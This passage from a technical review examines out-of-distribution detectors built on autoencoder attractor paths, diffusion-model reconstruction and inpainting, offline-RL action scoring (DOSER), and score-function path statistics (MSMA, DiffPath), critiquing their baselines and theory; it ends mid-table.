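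But the path has only one step. Without recursion, the classifier receives z(0), the code of the input. With two recursions, it receives z(1), the code of the first reconstruction. Dias Da Cruz and colleagues found that adding more steps didn't help. Their result supports reconstructing an image once and encoding the result. It gives little evidence about convergence to attractors, since the detector stops long before most paths would settle and doesn't measure where they would end.

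One reconstruction may be enough because the decoder can only draw on what it learned from familiar images. It replaces part of an unfamiliar image with familiar features, and the replacement can vary with the mask. The second encoding then turns these variations into different classes. This explanation doesn't require the training images to be attractors.

Dias Da Cruz and colleagues proposed the latent path itself as a further signal, but their detector doesn't score it.

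### Distance from the training attractors

The detector of Fumero and colleagues does score the path, and it needs no labels. They use ViT-MAE, a large masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet, without training it further. They take 2,000 ImageNet images, encode them, and apply the map f(z) = E(D(z)) until the squared length of a step falls below 0.00001 or the path reaches 500 steps. The endpoints form a reference set A. A test image then goes through the same iteration, which gives a path z(0), z(1), …, z(N), and its detection score is

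s(x) = average over i of d(z(i), A),

where d is the Euclidean distance from a code to the reference set. The formula doesn't specify whether d means the distance to the nearest attractor or an average over all 2,000, but their argument about basins fits the nearest one.

They give two reasons why this score should detect unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar image may settle at an attractor that no training image reaches, so its path stays far from A. It may instead lie in the basin of a training attractor, in which case they expect it to converge at a different speed from training images.

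The tests used ImageNet as the familiar data and four unfamiliar collections, two of which, SUN397 and Places365, contain photographs of scenes such as rooms and streets. The detector's AUROC was between 0.910 and 0.926, and its FPR95 was between 25.85% and 29.95%. The main comparison is with a nearest-neighbour method, which scores an image by the average distance from its code to the K closest training codes, with K = 2,000. An appendix adds comparisons with the Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error.

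| Score | SUN397 | Places365 | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to attractors | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| Nearest neighbours, K = 2,000 | 0.426 | 0.324 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Nearest neighbours, sign reversed | 0.574 | 0.676 | 0.106 | 0.314 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.495 | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.236 |

The nearest-neighbour baseline ranks the two collections of scene photographs as more familiar than ImageNet's own images. Reversing its sign (the third row, calculated from the second) would improve the result on those two collections but make it much worse on the other two, and the average AUROC would drop from 0.58 to 0.42. Even with the better sign chosen in advance for each collection, the baseline would have a lower AUROC than the path score on all four.

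The Mahalanobis distance comes much closer to the path score on Textures and iNaturalist. On iNaturalist its FPR95 was 31%, against about 30% for the path score. The path score's advantage over it is mostly on the two scene collections, which resemble each other, so they are hardly independent tests.

Reconstruction error detected out-of-distribution images no better than chance on three collections, and on the fourth it tended to be lower for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones. But a masked autoencoder may be an unfair test of this score, because filling in hidden patches is a different task from reproducing a fully visible image.

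### What a K of 2,000 measures

The effect of K depends on how many training codes the detector searches, which the paper does not specify. If it stores only the codes of the same 2,000 images that supplied the attractors, then K = 2,000 includes all of them, and the score is the average distance to the whole collection. For squared distances, this average equals the squared distance to the collection's mean plus a constant. Unsquared distances behave similarly, so the baseline would mostly measure how far a code is from the centre.

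Suppose the stored codes form four tight clusters of 500 at the corners of a square, at (±1, ±1). A familiar code at one corner is about 0, 2, 2 and 2.83 from the four clusters, an average of 1.71. An unfamiliar code in the empty centre is 1.41 from all of them, so the baseline rates it as more familiar. With K = 50, the familiar code scores about 0 and the unfamiliar one still scores 1.41, so the order is correct. The FPR95 of 100% on both scene collections means that every scene photograph fell below the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, which would happen if the scene codes lay nearer the centre.

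If the detector instead searches all 1.2 million ImageNet training images, 2,000 neighbours is a more ordinary choice, at about 0.17% of the images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), which established this baseline, used K = 50 for CIFAR-10 and K = 200 for CIFAR-100, or 0.1% and 0.4% of each dataset's 50,000 training images. An average ImageNet class has only about 1,200 images, so some of the 2,000 neighbours must still come from other classes.

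The baseline also differs from the original method in other ways. Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1, then score an input by its distance to the K-th neighbour alone, choosing K by validation. They call a compact, normalised feature space the key to the method's success, but Fumero and colleagues describe no such scaling. With features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues' method averaged an AUROC of 0.946 over five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.865 for the Mahalanobis distance.

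A properly tuned version might still do badly on ViT-MAE, whose features are learned without labels. Ding and colleagues found that likelihood did much worse on a masked autoencoder's features than on DINO's, so improving the encoder may help as much as improving the score. Fumero and colleagues include neither likelihood nor a smaller K among their baselines.

### Is it the path or the starting point?

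Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, the path score measures distances to attractors instead of training codes, and it averages over the whole path instead of using only the first code. Fumero and colleagues report no experiment that changes only one of these, so their results don't establish that the path matters.

The starting point could account for much of the score, as in their small autoencoders. If all paths approached their nearest training attractor at the same rate, the average would rank inputs the same way as d(z(0), A), apart from small effects of when each path stops. Computing d(z(0), A) takes one encoder pass, while computing the path takes up to 500 passes through both the encoder and decoder.

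Some indirect evidence suggests that the starting point isn't all that matters. By the nearest-neighbour score, scene photographs have codes closer to ImageNet's codes than ImageNet's own images do, yet their paths are farther from ImageNet's attractors. Either the attractors lie in a different part of the latent space from the codes, or the scene photographs end up somewhere else. In the first case, the distance from the starting code to the attractors might be enough for detection. In the second, the useful information would be in the endpoint, and averaging over the earlier steps would add little.

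Four scores on the same images would settle this:

- the distance from z(0) to the training codes, with K tuned on familiar data;
- the distance from z(0) to the training attractors;
- the distance from the endpoint z(N) to the training attractors;
- the average over the whole path.

The results may also depend on the choice of familiar test images. Fumero and colleagues write that they took 2,000 images from ImageNet's training distribution "as test samples" and computed the attractors from them, so the same images seem to have served as both the reference set and the familiar test set. If so, each familiar path ended exactly on an attractor in A, at distance zero, but unfamiliar paths did not necessarily do so. The baseline would have gained almost nothing from the overlap, because it averages 2,000 distances and only one of them is an image's zero distance to itself. The near-identical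 results on four very different collections would be consistent with this overlap, though they could have other causes. A test with ImageNet photographs not used to compute the attractors would remove the doubt.

### Do unfamiliar inputs converge faster or slower?

Dias Da Cruz and colleagues report that their networks converged faster for familiar test images than for unfamiliar ones. Fumero and colleagues expect the opposite when the unfamiliar input lies in the basin of a training attractor.

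Neither claim is based on measured speeds for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Dias Da Cruz and colleagues show reconstructions after one to four passes, in which the unfamiliar images keep changing for longer. Fumero and colleagues plot the length of each step in ViT-MAE and find that it shrinks exponentially, but only for 2,000 ImageNet images. They give no argument for their expectation about unfamiliar images.

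The claims are compatible in principle, because the expectation of faster convergence applies only to inputs in a shared basin. An unfamiliar input outside those basins could take much longer. In the two-point example, the same map makes an input at 0.05 settle more slowly than the familiar input at 1, and an input at 0.95 settle faster.

Within a shared basin, the estimate T ≈ log(ε/e0)/log(ρ) gives no general reason for unfamiliar inputs to converge faster. The contraction factor ρ is a property of the attractor, so in this estimate, inputs that end there differ only in their initial distance e0, and those that start farther away need more passes. Simple or bland images could plausibly converge faster if their codes happen to lie near an attractor, but this would be because of the short distance, not because the images are unfamiliar.

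If unfamiliar inputs did converge faster from the same starting distance, the path score could even become worse at detecting them. For example, under the stopping rule of Fumero and colleagues, a path that starts at distance 1 from a training attractor and halves that distance with each pass stops after 8 passes, with an average distance of about 0.2. A path that starts at the same distance but reduces it by only 1% per pass stops after 115 passes, still 0.31 from the attractor, with an average of about 0.6. The faster path gets the lower score and so looks more familiar. The size and even the direction of this effect depend on the starting distance and the stopping rule, so the average distance is a poor measure of speed.

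To settle the question, an experiment would have to count the passes for familiar and unfamiliar images in the same network, using familiar images that were not in its training set. The count should run until the path is within a fixed distance of its final endpoint, because a rule based on step length stops slow paths too early. Comparing only images that end at the same attractor would test the expectation of Fumero and colleagues, and matching those images by starting distance would show whether speed adds any information beyond distance. The experiment should cover both kinds of network, because unfamiliar inputs may behave differently in them. An autoencoder trained for 25,000 epochs on a few thousand images may store them individually, while ViT-MAE was trained on over a million.

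### Related work in 2026

Fumero and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2026, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either detector by that December. The closest recent work iterates diffusion models to study memorisation, and some of its findings are relevant to what a reconstruction path can reveal.

*From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes repeatedly feeding the output of Stable Diffusion's denoiser back into it at a fixed noise level. A memorised image stays the same, and a copy with a grey square over part of it returns to the original. At a higher noise level, the same damaged copy moves away from the original. The basin of a memorised image, meaning the set of inputs that return to it, therefore depends on the noise level the user chooses, and an input that looks familiar at one level may not at another.

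Settling at a stable state doesn't prove that an input is familiar either. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly adds and removes noise at different stages of training. Some cycles settle at stable states that match no single training image. These states are common around when the model starts to generalise, but they vanish with further training. Basins around individual training images form before the model reproduces those images in ordinary use. A detector based on attractors could therefore behave differently at two checkpoints that generate equally good images.

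Berlyand and colleagues propose using each fixed point of an autoencoder as the label for every input in its basin. They note that an autoencoder may have no fixed points until training has adjusted its weights. But the endpoint alone isn't enough to tell whether an input was familiar, as with the photographs that Radhakrishnan and colleagues stored.

Fumero and colleagues also ran repeated reconstructions with DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two image encoders trained without a reconstruction objective, using decoders that other researchers had trained for them. Over 300 passes on 500 ImageNet images, the codes stayed bounded, but the steps in latent space stopped shrinking after about 150 passes. Fumero and colleagues interpret this as either arrival in an attracting region or contraction at a factor very close to 1. They did not test detection with these encoders. If the steps level off above the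 tolerance, every path will run to the maximum number of passes, so the score will depend partly on that maximum.

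## Diffusion detectors that add noise and reconstruct at several levels

An autoencoder's bottleneck is part of its architecture, so changing it requires training another network. In a diffusion model, the noise added to the input acts as the bottleneck, and the user can set its level at test time. One trained model can therefore reconstruct the same input at many levels of fidelity, from almost exact copies to unrelated images.

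### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

With very little noise, nearly all of the input survives, so the model returns it almost unchanged whether or not it resembles the training images. With very heavy noise, nothing survives, so the model generates a new image like those it was trained on, and the error is large even for a familiar input. At levels in between, the noise destroys fine detail but leaves coarse structure such as layout and colour, and the model fills in the missing detail from what it learned in training.

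In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) reconstruct images with a model trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The model's noise levels run from 0 to 1,000. Reconstructions of house numbers resemble the originals up to a level of about 500 or 600. Reconstructions of other images start to differ from the originals at about 100 and have almost nothing in common with them by 400. Above 700, the outputs look like new samples for both kinds of input. The errors at all these levels form a profile that shows how much noise it takes before the reconstruction stops resembling the input.

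In the example with familiar inputs at −1 and +1 and an unfamiliar input at 0, one run of the ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of −1 and +1. If the denoiser runs many times, removing a little noise each time, the noisy value ends at −1 or +1, whichever is on its side of zero. The squared error for the input 0 is therefore always 1. For the input +1, the squared error is 0 unless the noise pushes the value below zero, in which case it is 4.

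| Noise variance | Average error at ±1 (familiar) | Error at 0 (unfamiliar) | Standardised error at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 1.00 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.00 | −0.1 |

The last column gives the error minus the familiar average, divided by the standard deviation of familiar errors at that level. Under the heaviest noise the ranking is wrong, but only slightly, because familiar errors vary so much there. The three standardised errors average about 0.6, compared with 0 for familiar inputs, so the combined score gives the correct ranking even if nobody knows which level to trust.

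### DDPM-OOD

The detector of Graham and colleagues, DDPM-OOD, applies this procedure to images:

1. Add noise to the input at 100 evenly spaced levels.
2. Denoise each noisy copy step by step until no noise remains.
3. Measure two distances between each reconstruction and the input. One is the mean squared error of the pixels. The other is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the features an image classifier computes from the two pictures.
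4. Standardise each of the 200 distances using held-out familiar images.
5. Average the results.

DDPM-OOD was trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN and tested on 15 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. In eight pairs, the unfamiliar set was the familiar images flipped vertically or horizontally. DDPM-OOD beat density-of-states estimation, the strongest likelihood-based method tested, on 13 of the 15 pairs.

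Their ablations separate the effect of using many noise levels from the effect of the perceptual distance. The first column of AUROCs below comes from a single reconstruction at level 250, a method they adapted from an earlier detector, AnoDDPM.

| Familiar against unfamiliar | One level, pixel error | All levels, pixel error | All levels, perceptual | All levels, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
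| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.802 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN against SVHN flipped vertically | 0.502 | 0.588 | 0.534 | 0.582 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.668 | 0.717 | 0.748 | 0.795 |

Using all the levels instead of one raises the average by about 0.05, and adding the perceptual distance raises it by another 0.08. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the extra levels barely help, and nearly all the improvement comes from the perceptual distance. Results on this pair also vary widely between implementations. Heng and colleagues later measured 0.390 for DDPM-OOD, while Javid and colleagues measured 0.944.

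The method did best on medical images. Graham and colleagues trained a model on each of six kinds of scan, such as chest X-rays and head CTs, and treated the other five as unfamiliar. The lowest AUROC was 0.993 at image sizes of both 64 and 128 pixels. But these are far-OOD tests, since a hand X-ray looks very different from a head CT.

### The cost, and the choice of levels

With a fast sampler that generates an image in 100 steps, denoising from all 100 levels takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 forward evaluations per image. An ordinary 1,000-step sampler would take 50,500. The published AUROCs come from the 5,050-evaluation version.

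Later papers usually list DDPM-OOD at 350 evaluations, close to the 343 that Graham and colleagues needed for a version with seven reconstructions. That version's AUROC averaged 0.764 over the 15 pairs, about 0.03 below the full version's. With 25 reconstructions and 1,225 evaluations, the average was only 0.006 below the full version's. Javid and colleagues timed the 350-evaluation version at 3.6 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, which might be fast enough for a medical scan but not for a moving car.

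Leaving out the heaviest noise levels, where reconstructions hardly depend on the input, reduces computation, but its effect on detection differs between datasets. When Graham and colleagues used only levels up to 200, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.685 to 0.456, so the detector ranked faces as slightly more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. For SVHN against its vertically flipped copy, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.627.

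Heavy noise helps with faces, possibly because pixel error at those noise levels ranks inputs, on average, by their distance from the average familiar image, as it does after a single denoising step. This score is crude but may work on some dataset pairs. Averaging over all levels avoids having to choose between them, but levels that are useless or misleading for a particular input then count as much as the others.

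The average also discards the shape of the profile, so an input with slightly raised errors throughout can have the same average as one with a single sharp peak. Graham and colleagues tried to use the shape by fitting a Gaussian mixture and a support vector machine to the errors of familiar images, but both did worse than the plain average on almost every pair. They suspect these more flexible methods overfitted to noise in the errors.

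### Hiding parts of the image

Adding noise damages every pixel in an image. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector, LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), that instead removes part of the image and leaves the rest intact. LMD divides the image into an 8 by 8 checkerboard, hides half of the squares, and has the diffusion model fill them in.

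The model needs no extra training to fill in the hidden squares. It starts from pure noise and denoises step by step. After each step, LMD overwrites the visible squares with the original pixels, noised to the current level, so the model has to make the hidden squares fit them. The next attempt hides the other half of the squares. After ten attempts, the detection score is the median perceptual distance between the original and the ten reconstructions.

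A single attempt can mislead, because the model may fill in a familiar image with something plausible but different, or happen to guess an unfamiliar one well. Repeated attempts show how well the visible half of an image generally predicts the hidden half. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the AUROC rose quickly over the first few attempts and levelled off at around ten.

Across 12 pairs of datasets, LMD averaged 0.907, and the next best method, the complexity correction to likelihood, averaged 0.833. LMD scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.607 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, it scored 0.914, well below the 0.981 from a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error.

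If a mask leaves the unfamiliar part of an image visible, the model fills in only the ordinary remainder, and the distance between the image and its reconstruction is small. Alternating the checkerboard ensures that every part is hidden at some point. On the datasets tested, a fixed checkerboard lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 or less, probably because the unfamiliar images differed from the familiar ones almost everywhere. Even with alternation, each square on a CIFAR image is only four pixels wide and always has visible neighbours, so the model can often fill it in by continuing their colours and edges, without recognising the object. This may partly explain the weak result on CIFAR-100.

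If a mask hides too much, the model changes even familiar images when it reconstructs them. With MNIST as the familiar set and handwritten Japanese characters as the unfamiliar one, a single large mask over the centre gave an AUROC below 0.5, compared with 0.984 for the checkerboard mask. *Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examined the SVHN house-number images that LMD rated most unfamiliar and found that the checkerboard, too, sometimes removed so much content that the model produced a different image. That would explain why LMD does worse than an autoencoder when SVHN is the familiar set.

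The best mask therefore depends on the data. For faces at 256 by 256 pixels, larger masks worked slightly better than the 8 by 8 checkerboard, since a face is predictable enough to restore from little evidence. Liu and colleagues also replaced the mask with noise at level 500 out of 1,000, keeping the ten attempts and the median. The AUROC was 0.600 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.976 against SVHN, almost as good as with masks. LMD's larger drawback is that it is slow. Ten attempts of 1,000 steps each take 10,000 forward evaluations, which Javid and colleagues timed at 191 seconds for one small image.

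### Projecting twice and subtracting

DDPM-OOD and LMD both have trouble telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, because the photographs differ only in the object shown. Choi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the background. Reconstruction alters every image's background to some extent, and when the background fills most of the picture, this change can outweigh the change in the object.

Their method uses what they call a projection: add a moderate amount of noise to an image and denoise it fully. At the right level, a projection turns an unfamiliar object into a familiar one and leaves the background roughly as it was. The result x′ is then a familiar image with the same kind of background as the input x. Projecting x′ again should change its background about as much as projecting x did, but should leave its object alone. The detector therefore subtracts the second change from the first:

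s(x) = d(x, Π_b(x)) − d(x′, Π_b(x′)), where x′ = Π_a(x).

Here Π_a and Π_b are projections at noise levels a and b, d is the perceptual distance, and both terms are averages over random noise.

Suppose the familiar data are photographs of churches. One test image is a church among dense trees, and another is a bridge under a plain sky. Leaves are hard to restore exactly, so the background of the church picture changes more than the sky behind the bridge. The numbers below are invented.

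| | Church among trees (familiar) | Bridge under plain sky (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in background | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Change in object | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| First distance, d(x, Π_b(x)) | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Second distance, d(x′, Π_b(x′)) | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Score after subtraction | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The church looks more unfamiliar than the bridge by the first distance alone, but the bridge has the higher score after the subtraction. A single reconstruction isn't enough to separate the two kinds of change, because it gives no estimate of how much the model would alter a familiar picture with the same background.

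The subtraction accounts for most of the method's gain on near-OOD data. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a single projection gave an AUROC of 0.667. Subtracting the second change raised it to 0.760, and summing the scores from several pairs of noise levels raised it to 0.775. With the same model, LMD scored 0.620. Choi and colleagues also tested the background explanation more directly on coloured digits, where the unfamiliar images had the same background colours as the familiar ones but showed different digits. The method's AUROC was 0.990, compared with 0.867 for an earlier classifier-based method that used labels.

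Most of the experiments used a consistency model, a network trained to map any point on the diffusion path to its clean end in one evaluation. A standard diffusion model produces better images but needs many steps for each projection, and in a smaller test it did no better (0.763 against 0.761 on CIFAR-100). Even with one-step projection, the main version averages over ensembles of 40 and 10 random projections, and Choi and colleagues describe it as much slower than other reconstruction methods. They tested only on 32 by 32 pixel images and warn that the weaker image quality of consistency models may matter more at high resolution.

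The subtraction works only if the first projection changes the object. If the noise is too light, the bridge stays a bridge, both distances are 0.10, and the score is zero. If it is too heavy, x′ is a new picture whose background is unrelated to that of x, and the subtraction adds error instead of removing it. Choi and colleagues had no unfamiliar data to tune on, so they looked for the noise levels that best separated familiar images from rotated copies of themselves, then combined several pairs of levels near those.

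The method also depends on the projection preserving familiar objects. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was only 0.577. This may be because a model of a hundred classes, many of them similar, often turns one familiar object into another, so familiar images also have a large first distance.

### Images that are easy to denoise

A CIFAR-10 model gives SVHN's house numbers low pixel errors because they are so easy to denoise, as Javid and colleagues explain with their gap decomposition. None of the three procedures overcomes this problem using pixel error. With pixel error alone, DDPM-OOD scored 0.402 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and LMD scored 0.155. Choi and colleagues found that the pixel distance between an image and its projection also tended to be lower for SVHN.

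All three score above 0.97 on this pair with the perceptual distance. In the pictures Liu and colleagues show, a CIFAR-10 model fills house numbers with speckled artefacts that nearly hide the digits. This may explain the scores, because the artefacts may add little to the squared error of a smooth, low-contrast image but completely change its texture, which a perceptual distance measures.

The improvement therefore comes mainly from the distance, not the series of reconstructions. The distance also uses knowledge from outside the familiar data, because the LPIPS network learned its features from a separate collection of labelled photographs. To avoid the outside network, Choi and colleagues tried a distance built from their own generative model's internal features, which scored 0.917 on SVHN and 0.734 on CIFAR-100. SSIM, a classical measure of structural similarity that uses no network,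 scored 0.328 on SVHN.

No distance is best for every pair of datasets. In the DDPM-OOD results, perceptual distance is close to chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and pixel error does better. For LMD on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, using features from SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels, raised the score from 0.607 to 0.713. A distance can't detect unfamiliar images if it doesn't measure the property that makes them different, however many reconstructions it compares.

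### Denoising error in offline reinforcement learning

Denoising error is also used outside images. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn the most reward from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying any actions itself. It often greatly overestimates the long-term value of actions missing from the record, and therefore prefers them. A detector for unfamiliar actions can prevent this.

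Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present DOSER in *Beyond Penalization*. It trains two diffusion models on recorded data, one for the actions taken in each state and one for the states. To score an action, DOSER adds noise at a randomly chosen level, denoises the action in a single step and measures the error. The threshold for flagging an action is a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded data. Each score takes only one forward evaluation, which matters because training requires a very large number of scores. They recommend measuring the error at several random noise levels for robustness, since each level acts as a different bottleneck.

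Choosing the noise level at random is a weakness if there are few draws. In the two-point example, a single denoising step gives a familiar input a larger error under heavy noise (0.80) than an unfamiliar input under light noise (0.64). With one random level and one threshold for all levels, the familiar input can therefore look more unfamiliar just because it received heavier noise. DDPM-OOD avoids this by standardising the error at each level separately, which DOSER's formula does not do.

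DOSER penalizes only some unfamiliar actions. A third network predicts the state that the action would lead to. If the second diffusion model rates that state as unfamiliar, or if the state's estimated value is lower than what the best familiar action would achieve, DOSER lowers the action's value. Otherwise it gives the action a bonus.

In a simple task where an agent moves along a line towards zero, the diffusion model's error separated recorded from unrecorded actions more cleanly than ensemble disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout or a variational autoencoder's error. Wang and colleagues also report that the diffusion model outperformed the variational autoencoder at detection on a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

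The effect on the agents' behaviour was smaller. On nine robot tasks, scored so that about 100 matches an expert, DOSER averaged 93.2 and the best earlier method 93.0. The fairest test of the detector itself is a simplified version of DOSER that penalises every unfamiliar action equally. It averaged 91.6, compared with 91.4 for SVR, an older method that also penalises unfamiliar actions equally but identifies them with a variational autoencoder. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that better detection of unfamiliar actions made little difference on these tasks. The best threshold also varied with the data. It was strict for narrow records of near-expert behaviour but had to be looser for mixed records so that DOSER would not reject familiar actions.

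## Diffusion detectors that measure the shape of the path to noise

DDPM-OOD and LMD use a diffusion model to reconstruct the input, then compare the finished reconstruction with the original. Other detectors instead record the network's output at a series of noise levels between the image and pure noise, and flag inputs whose outputs are unusual compared with those for familiar images.

### The size of the score function at several noise levels

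Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced the simplest of these detectors, multiscale score matching analysis (MSMA). It gives the network the input x and tells it to assume each of L noise levels in turn. At each level σ, it records the size of the score function, multiplied by σ to keep the levels comparable:

m_σ(x) = σ ‖∇ log p_σ(x)‖ = ‖D(x) − x‖ / σ.

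The second form follows from Tweedie's formula, so MSMA measures how far the denoiser would move the input at each noise level. These L numbers form a vector. MSMA fits a density, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to the vectors of the training images and flags inputs whose vectors are improbable under it.

A large score function doesn't always indicate an unfamiliar input. In the example with familiar inputs at −1 and +1, the unfamiliar input 0 lies at the bottom of a valley in the density or on top of a broad peak, depending on the noise, so its score function is always zero. With noise variance 4, the familiar inputs have m = 0.38, so a density fitted to familiar values of m flags the unfamiliar input's value of 0 as too low. With noise variance 0.25, the familiar inputs have m = 0.001, and the two kinds of input are almost impossible to tell apart.

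Mahmood and colleagues illustrate the need for several noise levels with a one-dimensional density that has its main peak at 10 and a small separate peak near 50. The slope at the small peak is almost zero, so a point there looks typical at noise levels of 0.1 and 10. At a level of 20, the noise blurs the small peak into the side of the main one, and the slope there becomes noticeable. But this much noise also makes points just outside the main peak look typical, so no single level works for both kinds of outlier. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST gave MNIST digits about the same values as clothing at the lowest noise level, but the vectors from ten levels mostly separated them.

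When Heng and colleagues tested MSMA on twelve pairs of datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.945, with 0.957 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.615 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Each input took only ten forward evaluations. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) applies the same idea to image patches to locate anomalies. MSMA's main inconvenience is that it needs a new network for each in-distribution dataset.

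### The path equation

MSMA treats the noise levels separately. DiffPath, a detector by Heng and colleagues, connects them by following the deterministic path that a diffusion model uses to turn an image into noise.

Let y(σ) be the point on this curve at noise level σ, starting from the image at σ = 0. The curve has to move points so that, at every level, their density equals the density p_σ of images with random noise added. Adding Gaussian noise spreads density out like heat:

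∂p_σ/∂σ = σ ∇²p_σ.

If points instead move with velocity v, the density changes at the rate −∇·(p_σ v), which is the net flow into each location. The two rates agree when v = −σ ∇ log p_σ, because p_σ ∇ log p_σ is just ∇p_σ. Tweedie's formula then gives

dy/dσ = (y − D(y, σ))/σ = ε̂(y, σ).

Since a noisy image is y = x + σε, the right-hand side is the network's estimate of the noise ε. The velocity of the path is therefore the network's ordinary output, and its size is the path's rate of change. MSMA records this size too, but at the original image, while DiffPath evaluates it at points along the path. Heng and colleagues use a version that shrinks the image as it adds noise, but undoing the shrinkage gives the same equation.

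The second signal is how the velocity changes along the path. Heng and colleagues call this the curvature and estimate it from two consecutive steps:

∂ₜε̂ ≈ [ε̂(y_next, t + Δt) − ε̂(y, t)] / Δt,

where t is the model's time variable, which increases with σ. This reuses outputs the detector already has. They describe it as a partial derivative that leaves out the effect of the moving image. In fact, both the image and the time change between the two evaluations, so the quotient approximates the full derivative along the path. It measures acceleration more than curvature in the geometric sense, since a point that speeds up along a straight line also has a nonzero value.

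### What the theorem says

Heng and colleagues justify these statistics with a theorem about two distributions P and Q, each with its own ideal denoiser. In the notation above, it states that

KL(P ‖ Q) = ∫ (1/σ) E‖ε̂_P(y, σ) − ε̂_Q(y, σ)‖² dσ,

where the integral runs over all noise levels and the average is over noisy samples y of P. (Their printed version, for shrunken images, divides by the noise level where their own proof leads to its square.) The more the two distributions differ, the more their noise estimates differ somewhere on the way to noise.

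For example, let P and Q be Gaussians with identity covariance and centres a and b. Their noise estimates differ by σ(a − b)/(1 + σ²) at every point. Dividing the squared length of this difference by σ and integrating over all σ gives ‖a − b‖²/2, which is the correct divergence.

The theorem is about the length of the difference between two vectors, but the detector compares the vectors' lengths, which can be equal even when the vectors point in opposite directions. The theorem also doesn't predict whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs will have larger values, so Heng and colleagues fit a density to the values of familiar images, as MSMA does.

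### The detector

DiffPath works as follows:

1. Carry the input to noise in ten steps along the path, recording the noise estimate ε̂ at each step.
2. Estimate ∂ₜε̂ from consecutive steps.
3. Add up all entries of ε̂ over all pixels and steps. Do the same for their squares and their cubes.
4. Compute the same three sums for ∂ₜε̂, which gives six statistics in total.
5. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the six statistics of familiar training images, and use the negative log-density of the test input as its detection score.

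A simpler version, DiffPath-1D, uses only the square root of the summed squares of ∂ₜε̂. Both versions take ten forward evaluations, like MSMA, but DiffPath uses one diffusion model for every task. Only the density in the last step needs refitting when the familiar data change.

### Two Gaussians and a third

Heng and colleagues illustrate the method with Gaussians N(a, I). In their version with shrinking images, a point on the path has velocity −a e^(−t) and acceleration a e^(−t), where t is time. Both have length ‖a‖e^(−t), so the path statistics are 3e^(−t) for a distribution centred at distance 3 from the origin and 5e^(−t) for one centred at distance 5. They conclude that the statistics separate two distributions better as their centres move apart. But the statistics are identical for centres a and −a, however far apart those centres are.

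The example also uses the velocity of the shrunken image, while the detector uses ε̂. For N(a, I) with its own ideal model, the noise estimate along the path from x has length

‖ε̂‖ = σ ‖x − a‖ / √(1 + σ²).

In d dimensions, samples from N(a, I) lie about √d from a, whatever a is. So if each Gaussian had its own ideal model, the noise estimates would be the same size for both, however far apart the centres were.

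They differ when one model processes both kinds of input. Suppose the model is ideal for N(c, I), so c replaces a in the formula. For samples of N(a, I), ‖x − c‖² averages d + ‖a − c‖². If c is at the familiar centre and the unfamiliar centre is 20 units away, the averages in 3,072 dimensions are 3,072 for familiar inputs and 3,472 for unfamiliar ones. The familiar values have a standard deviation of 78, so the detector separates the two almost perfectly. But if c is halfway between the two centres, both averages are 3,172, and size alone cannot separate them.

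The same problem explains why the theorem doesn't justify using a model trained on other data. When the task is to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, the theorem compares the score functions of those two datasets, and a model trained on CelebA estimates neither. Substituting the CelebA model for both would make the integral zero. The detector instead applies one fixed network to both datasets and relies on the resulting measurements being different, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

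Heng and colleagues support the substitution by observing that models trained on ImageNet or CelebA mapped images from other datasets to something close to Gaussian noise, although traces of the original image sometimes remained visible. This shows that the paths are reasonable, but only the detection results can justify using them for detection.

### One model for every task

Heng and colleagues tested DiffPath with CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as the familiar data, each against four other datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA and 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet. A network with random weights averaged 0.501, so the detector depends on what the model has learned. The next table splits the averages by whether a pair of datasets includes CelebA.

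| Diffusion model's training data | Six pairs without CelebA | Six pairs with CelebA | All twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
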